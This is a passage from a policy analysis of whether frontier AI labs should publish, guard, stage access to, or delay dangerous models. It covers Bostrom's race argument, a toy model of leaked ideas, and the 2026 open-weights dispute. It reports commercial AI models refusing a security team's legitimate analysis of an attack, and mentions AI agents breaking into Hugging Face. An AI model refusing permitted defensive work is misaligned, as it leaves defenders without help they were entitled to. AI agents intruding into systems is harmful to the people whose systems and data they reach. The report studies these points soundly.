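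A developer with a small lead can't pause for safety work without risking that lead. Bostrom imagined a control mechanism that takes six months to add and can be added only after the rest of the AI works. A laboratory that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is a month ahead may lose its place to a competitor that skips it. The same pressure applies to any safety method that makes an AI slower or less capable. With many competitors close behind, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

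He also worried about the number of people who could do harm. Suppose engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection against it stays very expensive. The more independent groups have the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the microbe, by accident or on purpose.

The AI race has become close. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so a leading laboratory that paused for six months could lose most or all of its lead to models that anybody can download. Anthropic's revised safety policy also fits Bostrom's argument, since the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

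Bostrom acknowledged several arguments for openness. Openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outsiders may be better at noticing danger, because developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, which they can measure. Developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins also have less reason to rush. He still judged that a closer race would probably raise the risk of catastrophe, but he called his conclusions tentative.

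He then separated several kinds of openness that other writers had treated together. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. Openness about what an AI can do had mixed effects, in his view, because it helps society prepare but may make competitors hurry. He objected mainly to publishing the science and code of the most advanced systems.

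This distinction weakens Hibbard's argument about corruption. A company could publish its weights and still secretly use its own copy to manipulate an election. To catch it, the public would need to know how the company was using its models, and an auditor or regulator can investigate that without the company publishing its weights.

Bostrom's argument also has a weakness, because a long lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. If a reckless laboratory is a year ahead, nobody else can check its AI with one of their own during that year. And if an insider steals the model, the thieves will also be ahead of everyone else.

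### What a leaked idea is worth

Bostrom included a small mathematical model in a footnote. Suppose that building an AI takes k separate ideas, and that a researcher comes up with each of them at an average rate of r per year. Over y years, the researcher's chance of finding any particular idea is

p = 1 − e^(−ry).

The chance of finding all k ideas is p^k, where p is the chance of finding each one. If the researcher finds each idea at a rate r of 0.1 per year and works for five years, ry is 0.5 and p is about 39%. The chance of finding three ideas is then 0.39³, or about 6%.

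He used the model to compare a lone researcher with a large team. It also shows how much a leak can help a small group of outsiders, if we treat the group as the lone researcher and suppose that an insider tells them some of the ideas.

| Ideas leaked | Ideas still to find | Chance that the group finds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6% |
| 1 | 2 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |

A laboratory with ten such researchers would find all three ideas about 98% of the time, which makes it 16 times as likely to succeed as the outsiders. If an insider leaks two of the ideas, the laboratory is only about two and a half times as likely to succeed, so the leak removes most of its advantage.

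Bostrom himself calls the model too simple to be realistic. Some ideas are harder than others, and a group that knows all three still needs computers and data to build the AI. The 100% therefore means only that the group knows how to build it.

The same model can be used to compare a leak with publication. Suppose ten malicious groups are working separately. If nothing leaks, the chance that at least one of them finds all three ideas is about 47%. If an insider gives two ideas to one group, the chance rises to 66%. If the laboratory publishes those two ideas, all ten groups have them, and the chance is 99%. The calculation leaves out defenders, who would also learn from the publication, so it can't show which is better overall. It measures only the extra danger that the defenders' gains would have to offset.

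### From a possible leak to release for everyone

The five premises in the first section show that restricted access can put the wrong people first. Someone who concludes that a laboratory should therefore publish its model also has to show that publication would do less harm than guarding it. Let L be the chance that the model leaks while the laboratory guards it, and let C be the harm to expect from the owners misusing it themselves. Publication lowers the risk only if

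harm from publication < L × harm from a leak + C.

The rough estimates earlier in this report put the yearly chance of a theft between 1.5% and 14% if 50 people have access to the weights. If C is ignored, a leak would have to do about seven times as much harm as publication for publishing to be the safer choice at 14%, and 67 times as much at 1.5%. At a careless laboratory with a 63% chance of a leak, it would have to do only 1.6 times as much.

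For hacking, a ratio of seven seems hard to reach. In the first section's invented example, thieves acting in secret had 80 days to attack, 1.6 times the 50 days available after publication. But publication would also bring in many more attackers. Both kinds of harm shrink if a similar open-weight model is only months away.

The ratio could be much higher if the danger lay in one group having an AI that nobody else had. Such a group might gain lasting power over everyone else, which it could not do if everyone had the same system. C would also be large in this case, since the legitimate owners would be tempted to seize the same power, which was Hibbard's main fear. The strength of the case for openness therefore depends largely on whether a reader fears one powerful holder more than many weaker ones, and the possibility of a leak doesn't settle that.

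### The dispute over open weights

The argument became political in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

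The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. On security, they mainly argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. They also warn against relying on a small number of closed models, because thieves can steal them, owners can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The insider scenario supports this warning, since one dishonest employee can defeat a closed model's protection.

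That month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which gave the signatories a good example. The site's security team wanted to use AI to analyse the records of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. With AI, the team finished in hours work that would normally take days. Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work.

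This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model nobody can switch off or restrict. It is weaker evidence for publishing the newest models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being several months behind the best closed models at hacking. A laboratory could also have given Hugging Face a less restricted version of a closed model. But the company would have needed approval before the attack, and smaller organisations are less likely to have it.

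Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but doubted that giving everyone an ability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to build and distribute. He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

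Amodei's example fits the delays in biological defence described earlier, though it doesn't show that attackers would also gain more than defenders in hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies careful filtering of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model, and calls for a more resilient society because prevention alone won't be enough. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of an open-weight developer, want stricter limits on what such models can do before release, because the developer can't add controls afterwards.

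Both sides oppose a ban and favour testing, so they are closer than their public quarrel suggests. The signatories want protections based on demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants to test for dangers in advance. His position is stronger for models that might help with a biological attack, because no one could withdraw the released weights once the harm had been demonstrated. For models without that ability, the signatories are right that restrictions would have serious downsides and prevent little harm.

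Companies on both sides stand to gain from the policies they recommend. The Straits Times notes that open-weight models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the presidential adviser David Sacks, feared safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. In November, a White House official said the administration strongly supported open-weight models.

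### Four policies compared

A laboratory about to build a dangerous new model could publish it, guard it more closely, let chosen defenders use it first, or delay building it.

| Policy | Who gets the system first | Who has a warning | What the laboratory can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone able to run it, on the same day | Everyone, but no earlier than the attackers | Nothing, because copies remain |
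| Guard more closely | The laboratory's staff, including any thief among them | Nobody outside, unless the laboratory tells them | Staff permissions and the decision not to publish, but not a theft |
| Staged access | The staff, then chosen defenders | Those defenders and anyone they tell | Partners' accounts, but not leaks of the flaws they find |
| Delay building | Nobody if all developers wait, or a rival if only one does | Anyone who takes the forecasts seriously | The delay |

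The last column is a reason for caution when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't close a published one. A laboratory that waits three months and finds no serious danger has lost three months, but if it publishes first and then finds the danger, it can do nothing about the copies. Seger and colleagues add that a model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish once society has better defences.

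But a promise to publish later is easy to break. As Bostrom pointed out, a developer that can close its work at the critical moment hasn't really committed itself to sharing the benefits. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a way to make the promise more binding. American laboratories, which want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft, would get it only if they released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent experts had evaluated the risks. The paper suggests that some models would be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, though perhaps not many.

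Guarding a model closely makes an insider's theft less likely but leaves outsiders unprepared if one succeeds. Staged access prepares some of them but also adds more insiders, though The Next Web notes that those in Project Glasswing don't receive the weights. The preparation is useful mainly in the first few months, before open-weight models catch up. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. If a laboratory kept a model from the public for two years but an equally capable one could be downloaded after six months, the last 18 months of secrecy would do very little to hold attackers back.

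Of the four policies, only delay leaves no new model to steal, at least while every developer takes part. Employees would still know how to build one, so an insider could sell that knowledge to somebody who wasn't waiting. Goertzel and Pitt thought an international ban would fail for a similar reason. Some countries would keep working on AI for the economic benefits, and secret research would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. If many countries broke the ban, the governments least concerned about safety might even be the first to build a powerful AI. Goertzel and Pitt advised building it sooner, before other groups had the tools to rush ahead. Their objection to a ban is weaker against a short pause by a few laboratories with a clear lead, since the laboratories could check each other more easily than a hundred governments could. Such a pause might give software maintainers time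 to fix flaws they already know about, but it would have to end before the lead ran out.
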